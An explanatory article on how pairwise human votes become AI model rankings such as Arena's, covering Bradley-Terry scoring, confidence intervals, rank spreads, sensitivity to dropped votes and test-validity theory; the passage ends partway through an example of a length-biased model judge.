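# Validity and statistical uncertainty in pairwise preference rankings of AI outputs

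## How pairwise votes become a ranking

A pairwise preference ranking orders AI models by how often their answers win when people compare them two at a time. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many thousands of these picks into one score for each AI model. The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a website that started in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena.

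### One vote on Arena

The user writes a prompt on any subject, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The user can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad", and a user who cannot decide can keep chatting with both models before voting (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It draws a new pair for the next prompt (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). The designers chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to hold tens of thousands of strangers to one grading standard, while anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

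Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast while the models' names are hidden count towards the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations in which a model's or company's name came up. The public ranking excludes votes from a separate mode in which users choose the two models themselves. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026, and it has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. Unlike votes cast with the four buttons, these all favour one answer or the other.

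By January 2024 the platform had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models for its text ranking. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors across the whole platform in *$100M in eight months*, a message from June 2026. The student project became a company in the spring of 2025 and took its present name in January 2026.

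### From votes to scores

Arena first used the Elo system, which chess federations have used for decades. Elo updates a player's rating after every game by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was, so recent games count more than old ones. This weighting suits chess players, whose skill changes, better than AI models, most of which stay the same once released, and Arena's early ratings were unstable. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that then ran the site, announced a change to the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each competitor's strength as constant and fits all the votes at once, regardless of their order.

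The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model $i$ a single number $\beta_i$ and supposes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference between their numbers:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

$\beta_i - \beta_j$ is the natural logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$, where the odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A program fits the model by searching for the $\beta$ values that make the recorded votes most probable.

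Leaderboards rarely print $\beta$ itself. They stretch it onto a scale that looks like chess ratings. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of an arena that the French government runs, give the conversion in full:

$$\text{score}_i = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta_i$$

One unit of log-odds therefore equals about 173.7 points, and a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. Arena calls its own rescaling "purely cosmetic", which is accurate because the rescaling doesn't change any predictions or ranks.

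Suppose model A wins 53% of its votes against model B. The odds are 53/47, or 1.128. The logarithm of that is 0.120, and 0.120 times 173.7 is 21 points. If A wins 64% of the time, the odds are 1.78, the logarithm is 0.575 and the gap is 100 points. Reading the scale in the other direction gives a feel for the gaps that leaderboards print:

| Gap in points | Expected wins in 100 votes | Where such a gap occurs |
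|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51 | First and second place on Arena's text ranking, 22 November 2026 |
| 21 | 53 | The first worked example |
| 34 | 55 | First and fifteenth place on the same ranking |
| 100 | 64 | The second worked example |
| 222 | 78 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) and the small model Granite 4.1 8B (1,305) |
| 400 | 91 | Ten-to-one odds |

Fifteen places at the top of the table thus separate models that voters would split 55 to 45.

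With only two models, the fit reproduces their win rate. With three or more, it usually can't match every pairwise win rate exactly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 64 of 100 votes. A 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of 100 points, but if A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should beat C about 76 times, not 64. No three ratings can therefore reproduce all three results. The best fit puts A 67 points above B and B 67 above C, which matches each model's total number of wins but is somewhat off for all three pairings.

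When votes disagree in this way, the scores also depend on how often each pair meets. If A and C had met far more often than the other pairs, the fit would match their result more closely, and A's lead over B would shrink from 67 points towards 50. Arena does not show all pairs equally often. Chiang and colleagues describe a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. They correct for this by giving each vote a weight inversely proportional to the chance of its pair being shown, so that the scores estimate what a uniform mix of pairings would give.

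The formula uses only wins and losses, so a ranking needs a rule for handling ties. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which moves every win rate towards 50% and narrows the gaps between scores. In November 2026, first and tenth place were 29 points apart in Arena's full table. In the version that Arena computes without ties, which drops 964 of the leading model's 4,273 votes, the gap was 36 points.

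### What a difference means, and models that never met

Adding 50 to every $\beta$ doesn't change the predicted win probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The overall level of the scores therefore has to be set by convention. Zilinskas and colleagues set the average score to 1,000. Under that convention, adding a batch of weak models would raise the reported score of every older model, even though their chances of beating each other had not changed. Scores of 1,100 in two different arenas therefore can't be compared directly.

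Scores are based only on differences between models, so they don't measure whether a model's answers are any good. A 20-point gap can separate two excellent models or two hopeless ones. A user who votes "both are bad" is judging the quality of both answers, which a statistical model built on differences cannot represent.

The differences between scores allow comparison of models that users never saw together. LLaMA 13B, which Meta released in 2023, is number 426 of 427 in Arena's text ranking. It has almost certainly never been compared directly with Gemini 4 Carbon, the current leader. But users compared LLaMA 13B with other models available at the time, some of which stayed in Arena long enough to be compared with later ones, and so on to the present. The fit adds up the gaps along all such chains at once. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, the model predicts that A would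 beat C 76 times in 100, even if no user ever compared the two. The fit requires a chain of votes between any two models. It also fails if any group of models has won every vote against the rest, because the best-fitting gap would then be infinite.

Such a prediction depends on the assumption that a single number can describe each model's strength and that this strength stays the same throughout the chain of comparisons. LMSYS ran into this problem in 2023, after OpenAI replaced the March version of GPT-4 with a newer one in June and Arena retired the old version. By December the fit rated the retired version at 1,201 and its successor at 1,152, a 49-point gap that implies the old version would win 57 of every 100 votes between them. LMSYS offered three explanations: the users and their prompts might have changed over the summer, the old version had never faced the models added after July,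 or people might really have liked it better. LMSYS then returned the old version to Arena and paired it directly with the new one. After about 1,000 new votes, the old version was still doing well against other models, which favours the third explanation but does not quite rule out the first two.

### Model judges and other arenas

Human votes take time to collect, and developers often want results overnight. A model judge is an AI model that casts pairwise votes in place of a person. It receives the prompt, both answers and an instruction to say which is better, and a program records its choice as it would a human vote. Chiang and colleagues name MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two sets of fixed questions from 2023, as prominent examples of using OpenAI's GPT-4 to approximate human judgement. The Arena team helped start the practice, and Arena's *How It Works* lists the 2023 paper that introduced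 "LLM-as-a-judge" among its own research.

The Bradley-Terry formula does not depend on who votes. Votes from a model judge produce scores on the same scale as votes from people, with the same kind of uncertainty interval. A developer can buy nearly any number of these votes, and with enough of them the scores converge on the judge's preferences. Finding out how closely those match people's preferences requires a comparison with human votes.

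The number of human arenas has also grown. Compar:IA, the French arena in Zilinskas and colleagues' study, belongs to the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate, and opened to the public in October 2024. It works much as Arena does. Users see two anonymous answers, continue for as many turns as they like, and vote for one side or a tie. Its July 2026 data release contains roughly 208,000 reactions to at least 119 models. The collection is small compared with Arena's, but its main voters are French speakers.

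Other rankings cover narrower tasks. Arena keeps separate tables for web development, images, video, search and documents. Rozier (2026), in *Web design*, reproduces 23 rankings from Design Arena, where internet users judge websites, games, mobile apps and 3D work without knowing which model made them. On a smaller scale, Pax Historia's *Pax Arena Methodology* describes an online game that ranks the models that write its content from players' blind choices, again using a Bradley-Terry fit. But Arena's table for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, also uses behaviour such as retries and file downloads, so its scores measure something different from the text scores.

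### Who relies on the rankings

Developers are the ranking's heaviest users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses it and that Arena's income, which was running at $100 million a year in June 2026, comes from selling evaluations. Labs also put unreleased models on the site under codenames to see how users respond to them. In June 2025, LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable because the labs are its customers.

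Buyers use the tables to weigh quality against price. On 22 November 2026, Arena listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 points and about five cents for a typical task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1,498 points and about one cent. The more expensive model's 29-point lead means winning 54 of every 100 votes between the two, which some buyers will think is worth the money and many will not. The press uses the tables as a source of weekly news. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a digest of the rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, led its 23 November issue with a Google model entering in third place.

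All of these readers act on a number from the table, and two questions bear on whether they should. The first is how precisely the votes determine the score. In Arena's full table for November 2026, the leader had 1,526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes, and the model in sixth place had 1,503 ± 3 from 84,375 votes. Those margins are confidence intervals, and they narrow as votes come in.

Zilinskas and colleagues write that arena rankings measure human preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability. IT之家 similarly warns that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability. A reader who wants to know which model gives the most accurate medical information therefore needs some reason to think that voters prefer accurate answers, and the ±10 does not provide one.

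## What the confidence interval covers

The ±10 beside the leader's 1,526 points is a 95% confidence interval. If Arena collected a new set of votes many times in the same way and computed an interval from each set, about 95% of those intervals would contain the target quantity, which is the score the estimate would settle on if voting continued indefinitely. Arena has only one set of votes, so it has to use the variation within that set to estimate how much another would differ.

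### Redrawing the votes

Suppose people cast 2,000 votes between models A and B, and A wins 1,060 of them, which gives it a 53% win rate and a lead of 21 points. To find the sampling uncertainty of this lead, the bootstrap uses the 2,000 votes as a stand-in for the public. A program picks a vote at random, puts it back, and repeats this until it has 2,000 picks. Some votes come up two or three times, and about 37% never come up. The program then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the new set. One redraw might contain 1,082 wins for A, which makes the lead 29 points, and another might contain 1,038, which makes it 13. After a thousand redraws, the program sorts the leads and drops the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining leads give a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 36 points.

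With more than two models, the steps are the same, but each fit returns a score for every model. LMSYS's 2024 paper on Arena's statistics used a variant called the pivot bootstrap, which measures how far the scores from the resampled data differ from the original score and mirrors that range around it.

A thousand refits take time. The "sandwich" standard error needs only one fit and some matrix algebra. In its usual form the estimated variance of the scores is

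$$\hat V = H^{-1} B\, H^{-1}, \qquad H=\sum_t w_t\,p_t(1-p_t)\,x_t x_t^{\top}, \qquad B=\sum_t w_t^2\,(y_t-p_t)^2\,x_t x_t^{\top}$$

$y_t$ is 1 if the first model won vote $t$ and 0 if it lost, and $p_t$ is its fitted probability of winning. The vector $x_t$ has a 1 for the first model, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere, and the weight $w_t$ corrects for how often the site shows the pair. One model's score stays fixed so that $H$ has an inverse. In the sandwich formula, $H$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the scores move, and $B$ measures how far the actual votes fell from the predictions. The interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

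LMSYS compared bootstrap and sandwich intervals by replaying 213,576 past votes and found that they often looked identical. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples, and LMSYS chose them because they were narrower in large ones. The site's older public code still used the bootstrap. Its replacement, Arena-Rank, uses a closed-form formula, which LMArena says is part of why the package runs more than 30 times faster.

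With two models and equal weights, the sandwich formula shrinks to one line. For $n$ votes and a win rate $p$, the interval around the lead extends on each side by

$$1.96 \times \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

At a 53% win rate, this comes to about 15 points for 2,000 votes, which matches the bootstrap result, and about 3 points for 50,000. The 21-point lead could be anywhere from 6 to 36 points with 2,000 votes, and from 18 to 24 with 50,000. Because of the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many votes.

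### What the scores would settle on

The Bradley-Terry model is a simplification that nobody expects voters to follow exactly. Its logistic curve is also a choice. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) mentions an older variant based on the normal distribution and explains that statisticians usually prefer the logistic one because it fits real data better and is easier to compute. There would therefore seem to be no "true Bradley-Terry score" for a confidence interval to contain.

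LMSYS avoids the problem by defining the target as the best-fitting scores, whether or not the fit is good. Imagine that the site goes on collecting votes for ever from the same kind of voters, with the same kind of prompts, and gives every pair of models equal weight. The target is the set of scores that would make those endless votes most probable. Such scores satisfy one equation for every model $i$:

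$$\sum_{j\neq i}\left[\,q_{ij}-\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}\right]=0$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the share of votes that $i$ would really win against $j$. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, every bracket is zero. If it is false, the brackets only cancel out in the sum, and the fit matches only each model's average win rate. The target scores therefore put the models in the order of those averages.

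Suppose model A beats model B in 55 of 100 votes, B beats C in 80 and A beats C in 60. B's average win rate is 62.5% and A's is 57.5%, so the target puts B about 25 rating points above A, although most voters who see the two side by side prefer A. With a million votes, the confidence interval around this gap would be tiny and correct for the target, but a reader who used it to predict the result of A against B would wrongly expect B to win.

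The mix of pairs shown to voters can reverse this order. If the site showed A and B together ten times as often as the other pairs, a fit without Arena's corrective weights would put A about 27 points ahead of B, even though voters' preferences hadn't changed. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, warn that when the statistical model is false, different rules for choosing pairs can lead to different rankings, however many votes are collected.

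Other fitting methods estimate different quantities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines scores as the closest match to the log-odds for all pairs, which in the example would put B 34 points ahead instead of 25. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares ranking methods on questions that have right answers. It shows that a Bradley-Terry fit and a plain average of correct answers each converge as data grow, but generally to different quantities, so the two rankings may differ even with unlimited data.

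The intervals remain valid when the model is wrong because neither method relies on the model to measure how much the votes vary. The bootstrap resamples real votes instead of simulating them from the fitted curve, and the middle term of the sandwich estimator uses the actual differences between votes and predictions. The fitted scores depend on a sum of many small contributions, one per vote, and such sums follow a bell curve around their long-run value, with a width that can be estimated from the votes. Peter Huber (1967) and Halbert White (1982) proved this for fits of this kind. Sargent and colleagues extend the result to sites that choose the next pair based on earlier votes, as long as every pair has some chance of being shown and each vote is weighted according to that chance.

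LMSYS also checked coverage by simulation. They drew scores at random, generated votes from them, computed intervals and counted how often the intervals contained the scores. Coverage was close to the intended rate for any number of models, and the intervals grew wider as the number of models rose. But the simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, so the claim that the intervals reach the intended coverage with real voters depends on the theorems.

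### What every redraw has in common

Each redraw comes from the same pile of votes, so it can only show variation that the pile contains. People who never visit Arena appear in none of the thousand sets. The prompts are always the ones that Arena's visitors thought of typing. The dates are the same too: when the March version of GPT-4 came out 49 points above its successor in 2023, no amount of redrawing could have told LMSYS whether the public had changed over the summer. And every vote answers the question on the buttons, which asks which response the user prefers and never which one is correct. A change in the site, the public, the period or the question brings a new target, and the old interval puts no limit on how far away that is. (The distance from the target to the quality that a reader cares about is systematic error, which more votes leave as it was.)

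The usual methods also suppose that each vote is a separate draw. Votes from one person are not. Someone who likes short answers will like them in the next vote as well, and fifty votes from that person carry less information about the public than one vote each from fifty people. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

$$1 + (\bar m - 1)\,\rho$$

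Here $\bar m$ is the average number of votes per person and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if two votes from the same person are no more alike than two from different people, and 1 if votes from the same person always agree. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to benchmark questions grouped by subject, but the formula also works for votes grouped by person.

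If 40 people each cast 50 of the 2,000 votes between A and B, and the correlation between votes from the same person is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 2,000 votes are then equivalent to about 340 independent ones, and the interval widens by the square root of 5.9, from ±15 points to ±37. A's lead of 21 points no longer clearly differs from zero. A program that resamples individual votes would still give ±15, because it treats them as independent.

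How much this matters on Arena depends on how unevenly people vote. In the 2024 data, the average user had cast 2.7 votes. If every user cast that many votes, the same correlation would make the intervals only 8% too narrow. But some users vote far more often. When LMSYS tested its filter against abusive voting, it sampled 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each. Heavy voters have a disproportionate effect because they supply a larger share of the votes.

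The remedy is to resample people, keeping each person's votes together. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which readers chose between stories from different models, resampled readers and, separately, pairs of stories. In 12 of 18 cases, the votes varied more with the reader than with the pair. Resampling pairs produced ten results whose intervals excluded an even split. The paper calls this method "more liberal" because it ignores which reader cast which vote. A fuller statistical model gave results that agreed with those from resampling readers.

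The risk is greatest in small studies. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, ranks six models from 2,696 votes cast by seven people and computes bootstrap intervals by resampling individual votes. The intervals therefore describe how the scores might shift if the same seven people voted again, but give little information about how another seven would vote. Resampling people instead would not solve the problem, because seven are too few to show how much people vary.

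### From scores to ranks

Readers of a leaderboard look at the ranks more than the scores, and a rank depends on the errors in every score. Since November 2025, LMArena has printed a "rank spread" beside each rank, calculated from the confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

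*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives results for 45 models from a public set of Arena votes, and these illustrate the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an interval from 1,058 to 1,070 points. Three models had intervals wholly above 1,070, so its best possible rank was fourth. Seven models, including those three, had intervals that reached above 1,058, so its worst was eighth.

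The spreads can be very wide when there are few votes. Sargent and colleagues found that the first-place model in Arena's mathematics ranking in October 2026 had a spread from 1 to 29.

Arena's post defines ties loosely, calling two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the same data, OpenAI's o3 had a score interval from 1,076 to 1,089 and a rank spread from 2 to 7, which overlaps Gemini 2.5 Flash's spread of 4 to 8. The two are tied by that definition, even though their score intervals don't overlap and o3 was very probably ahead.

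The rank spread can also be wrong because each 95% interval misses the model's true score one time in twenty. Among 45 models, two or three intervals will miss on average, and a single miss can distort the ranks of several models. LMSYS pointed this out in 2024 and computed a wider region that contains all the scores at once with 95% confidence. They described this correction as "technically required" for ranks but also conservative, and showed the intervals with and without it.

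Neuhof and Benjamini correct the ranks directly. They test each model against each of the other 44 and count how many are clearly better and how many clearly worse. To limit false alarms across the 44 tests, they use Holm's procedure, which applies the strictest threshold to the strongest result and relaxes it for each result after that. With a 2.5% error rate on each side, the strongest result must have a p-value below 0.025 divided by 44 (about 0.06%), the next below 0.025 divided by 43, and so on until one fails.

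Their corrected intervals match Arena's published spreads for 23 of the 45 models. They are wider for 21 and narrower for one. A few rows show the typical sizes:

| Model | Score interval | Published rank spread | Corrected rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,120 to 1,133 | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | 1,076 to 1,089 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,058 to 1,070 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
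| Gemma 3 27B | 1,008 to 1,022 | 14 to 24 | 11 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 971 to 983 | 27 to 32 | 25 to 35 |
| Magistral Medium | 878 to 903 | 43 to 45 | 44 to 45 |

Arena's uncorrected method does so well because its rule is stricter than an ordinary test. If two models have equal and independent errors, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the models is 2.8 times its standard error, whereas an ordinary test requires 1.96. This stricter threshold happens to correct for about nine comparisons. That is too few for models in the crowded middle of the table, where most of the widening occurs.

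The corrected intervals are valid for one model at a time. Neuhof and Benjamini note that this is not enough for a reader who picks out the winner after seeing the table, because the top model ranks first partly through luck.

A simple way to get an interval for a model's rank is to redraw the data, rank the models each time and take percentiles of the ranks. In simulations of models scored on shared tasks, this method reached 98% coverage when all the models differed, but only 66% when some were exactly equal. Tied models have no single true rank. If three models share second place, they occupy ranks 2 to 4 together, and a valid interval for any of them has to include all three ranks. The method therefore becomes unreliable as the top models on a leaderboard become nearly equal, which is when readers most need the interval.

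### How many votes a small difference needs

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the number of votes that a comparison needs. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, writes $\delta$ for the distance of the win rate from 50% and arrives at

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

The constant comes from two demands. The test should raise a false alarm in only 5% of cases where the models are equal, which takes 1.96 standard errors, and it should detect a real difference 90% of the time, which takes another 1.28. The sum squared is about 10.5, and the variance of a single near-even vote, one quarter, brings that down to 2.63. The formula counts only votes for one side or the other, cast directly between the two models:

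| Win rate | Gap in points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100 | 134 |
| 56% | 42 | 731 |
| 55% | 35 | about 1,050 |
| 53% | 21 | about 2,900 |
| 51% | 7 | about 26,300 |

Confirming the 7-point gap between first and second place on Arena's text ranking in November 2026 would take about 26,000 votes directly comparing the two models. The leader had 4,273 votes in total, against all opponents. Even if one model were preferred in 53% of comparisons, 2,000 votes would detect the difference only about three times in four.

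Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal. Lee examined pairs of Arena models with at least 200 deciding votes. Most were easy to tell apart. In the median pair, the win rate was 32 percentage points from 50%, a gap that takes 26 votes to detect. But 17.6% of the pairs were within 10 points of an even split, as were 14% of the comparisons in a collection of votes on generated images and 41% in one on computer code. Lee discards ties, which don't show which model is ahead, and calls this a best case.

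A site can save votes by choosing well which models to pair. LMSYS tested Arena's pairing rule on simulated votes, generated from scores fitted to real votes. To estimate the win rates to a set precision, the rule needed 4,400 votes and random pairing needed 6,800. The saving was much smaller for the Bradley-Terry scores, which needed 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing. It was probably smaller because a vote on almost any pair helps to place both models relative to the others.

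In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) also choose the prompts, favouring those on which people are likely to have a clear preference. A sorting algorithm decides which two models to compare, and voting on a pair stops once the evidence for one side is strong enough. The procedure produced good rankings with about 7 to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

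Choosing prompts this way would bias the result if the procedure did not reweight the votes. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a model wins 90% of votes on one and 60% on the other. Its target win rate is 75%. If the procedure shows the first prompt three times as often as the second, the raw average rises to 82.5%, and giving each vote on the first prompt less weight brings it back to 75%. With this weighting, choosing prompts this way makes the estimate converge faster to the same target.

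Lee shows that when every type of prompt is about equally informative, no way of dividing the votes among them does much better than following their natural proportions. This is compatible with the result from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who also attribute their gain to differences between prompts. Arena can use only part of their method because its users write their own prompts.

Model judges can also reduce the number of human votes needed. Sargent and colleagues have a judge predict the votes on many prompts that no person has rated, then use human votes to estimate and subtract the judge's errors. The method gives little weight to a poor judge, and it still estimates human preference, whatever the judge prefers. In simulated experiments it cut costs by up to 53%. They also prove that an imperfect judge can never entirely replace random human voting.

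### Dropping a handful of votes

Confidence intervals show how much scores could vary because of random variation in which votes are collected. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined a worst case, the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first.

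Trying every subset of 57,000 votes is impossible, so they approximate. After fitting the scores once, a program calculates how much the gap between two models would move if each vote in turn weighed slightly less. It sorts the votes by this influence, removes the most influential ones and refits the model on the rest. Every change that Huang and colleagues report is therefore real, because they recomputed the ranking without the votes in question. The search can miss smaller sets that would also work. They ran it on several collections of votes on AI models and, for comparison, on two sports:

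| Data | Who or what decides | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
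| MT-Bench | Model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing two votes from the Arena data moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, it had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote affects a score in proportion to how unlikely its result was under the fitted scores. A loss that had a 5% chance of happening affects the score nearly twice as much as a loss in an even match.

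By a rough calculation, the two versions were at most about one point apart. The average model in this dataset took part in about 1,800 comparisons, and at that number, removing two big upsets moves a score by about one point. The version that gained had taken part in more comparisons than any other model, so its score should have moved less. The lead was therefore many times smaller than the confidence intervals, and anyone who looked at them could already see that first place was a toss-up between these two versions.

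Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is steadier because experts judged it on 80 carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also has only six models, and their scores are further apart. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. The basketball data are evidence against reading a low percentage as a sign of careless voting, because NBA results don't depend on anyone's taste, yet 17 of nearly 110,000 were enough to change the top team.

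One version of the test uses a ranking that takes uncertainty into account, to see whether the fragility goes away. Every model that no other model clearly beats shares first place, and a change means that a model joins or leaves that group. On Chatbot Arena, such a change took 29 votes (0.05%) instead of two. This is still a small number, but a model can join the group when the end of one interval moves just past the end of another, so the test again picks up a near-tie, now at the edge of the group.

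Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, set a stricter condition, that the lower-ranked model must end up so far ahead that the two intervals no longer overlap. Meeting it took on average 13 times as many changes as swapping the order, though in several datasets changes to fewer than 5% of the votes were enough. Their search needed five removals, rather than two, to change first place in the same Arena data, so the count depends on the method.

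Removing votes at random affects the rankings far less. When Huang and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the Arena votes, first place stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In the other datasets, it never changed.

When two models are compared, collecting more votes at the same win rate narrows the confidence interval but doesn't change the share of votes that must be removed to erase the lead. If model A has 1,060 wins and 940 losses, removing 120 of its wins, or 6% of the votes, erases its lead. With 26,500 wins and 23,500 losses, the interval is five times narrower, but removing 3,000 wins, again 6% of the votes, still erases the lead. At a 50.5% win rate over a million votes, A leads by 3.5 rating points with an interval of ±0.7. This rules out a tie beyond reasonable doubt, but removing 10,000 of A's wins, or 1% of the votes, would still erase the lead.

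A lead can be statistically certain and still depend on a small minority of votes. The win rate shows this when there are only two models, but the link between votes and ranks is harder to see when there are dozens. The test finds the votes on which a rank depends, so that someone can read those conversations and check whether the voters had good reasons. It also doesn't assume that the votes are independent.

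## What it means for a ranking to be valid

A ranking is valid to the degree that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of a stated construct, the quality that someone wants to capture, such as helpfulness or factual accuracy. One way to check validity is to ask whether voters had good reasons for their choices. The concept of validity comes from psychological testing, where psychologists also put numbers on qualities that nobody can observe directly and have argued for about a century over what justifies those numbers.

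### Tests, constructs and interpretations

*Zen and the art of validity theory* (Borsboom, 2015) recounts that early testers called a test valid if it measured what it claimed to measure. This definition is clear, but it gives testers no way to check whether a test meets it. One solution was to compare scores with an outside standard, or criterion. For example, an employer may well use a block-arranging test if it predicts who will do the job well, even if the employer does not care whether applicants can arrange blocks.

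Many qualities have no definitive criterion for checking whether a test measures them. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Students who score high on it have sweatier palms after hearing that they failed an exam. This fits anxiety but also academic ambition, since ambitious students mind failing too. The tester therefore looks for facts that only one explanation predicts. The anxiety explanation gains support if high scorers also strike their friends as tense, and the ambition explanation loses support if scores are unrelated to career aims. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a quality its nomological network.

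We can test an interpretation of an AI ranking by checking what it predicts. If Arena's scores measure helpfulness, people who use a higher-ranked model should finish more of their tasks, and adding bold headings to a useless answer should not win it votes. Each failed prediction counts against the interpretation. But people first need to agree on the construct, in this case helpfulness. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Readers of an AI ranking could disagree in the same way if one takes "helpful" to mean "solved my problem" and another takes it to mean "was pleasant to deal with".

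*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. On this view, the same Arena scores can be good evidence of what visitors like and poor evidence of medical accuracy. Messick describes two ways an interpretation can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure. Arena's ranking has this problem when it is used as a guide to long projects, because conversations in LMSYS's 2024 data averaged only 1.3 turns. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside that quality affects the scores, as when a friendly tone wins votes on factual questions.

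Whether an influence is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. Messick's example is skill at communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader quality that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, clear layout is part of helpfulness but not of factual accuracy.

Messick's view shaped the current professional definition of validity. The *Standards* for testing, published jointly by three American associations, define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) stresses that interpretation and use form a single idea here, so testers cannot validate a test in general and then look for uses for it. By this definition, a company that picks a customer-service model from Arena's table and a hospital that picks a diagnostic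 one each need evidence that the ranking is valid for their own use.

### Borsboom's objection

In the 2015 review, Borsboom complains that the consensus theories can be used to answer almost any question about test scores except the original one, whether the test measures what its makers want. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

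Leaderboards can fail either condition. The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model one score whatever the votes look like, so a score is not evidence that the votes reflect a single quality. If model A is better at code and model B is better at poetry, "general quality" may be only an average over the prompts that people happened to type.

The causal condition excludes a more deceptive case, in which a ranking correlates with accuracy even though accuracy never influenced a vote. Suppose that voters simply prefer longer answers, and that large models write longer answers and also make fewer mistakes. The ranking will correlate with accuracy until somebody trains a small, error-prone model to write long answers. Ordinary benchmarks have a related problem. When researchers use standard statistical models to extract underlying capabilities from many benchmark results, the "capabilities" often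 track the size of the AI model, according to the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025).

Messick would call the effect of length construct-irrelevant variance, so he and Borsboom would agree about that ranking. They disagree about what "valid" describes. Borsboom uses it for a fact about the test, which may hold even if nobody has evidence for it, while Messick uses it for a judgement of the evidence. Messick's usage is more practical for readers of a leaderboard, who have only evidence to go on. Borsboom's condition is still useful for specifying what that evidence must show, namely that models score higher because they are more helpful or more accurate.

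### A ranking that repeats perfectly

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, whatever it measures. Suppose a model judge is told to choose the more accurate of two answers but always chooses the longer one. A developer runs it on 10,000 stored pairs of answers from three models. Model A usually writes the most and model C the least, so A ranks first and C last. When the developer runs the judge again the next day, every vote and score is identical.

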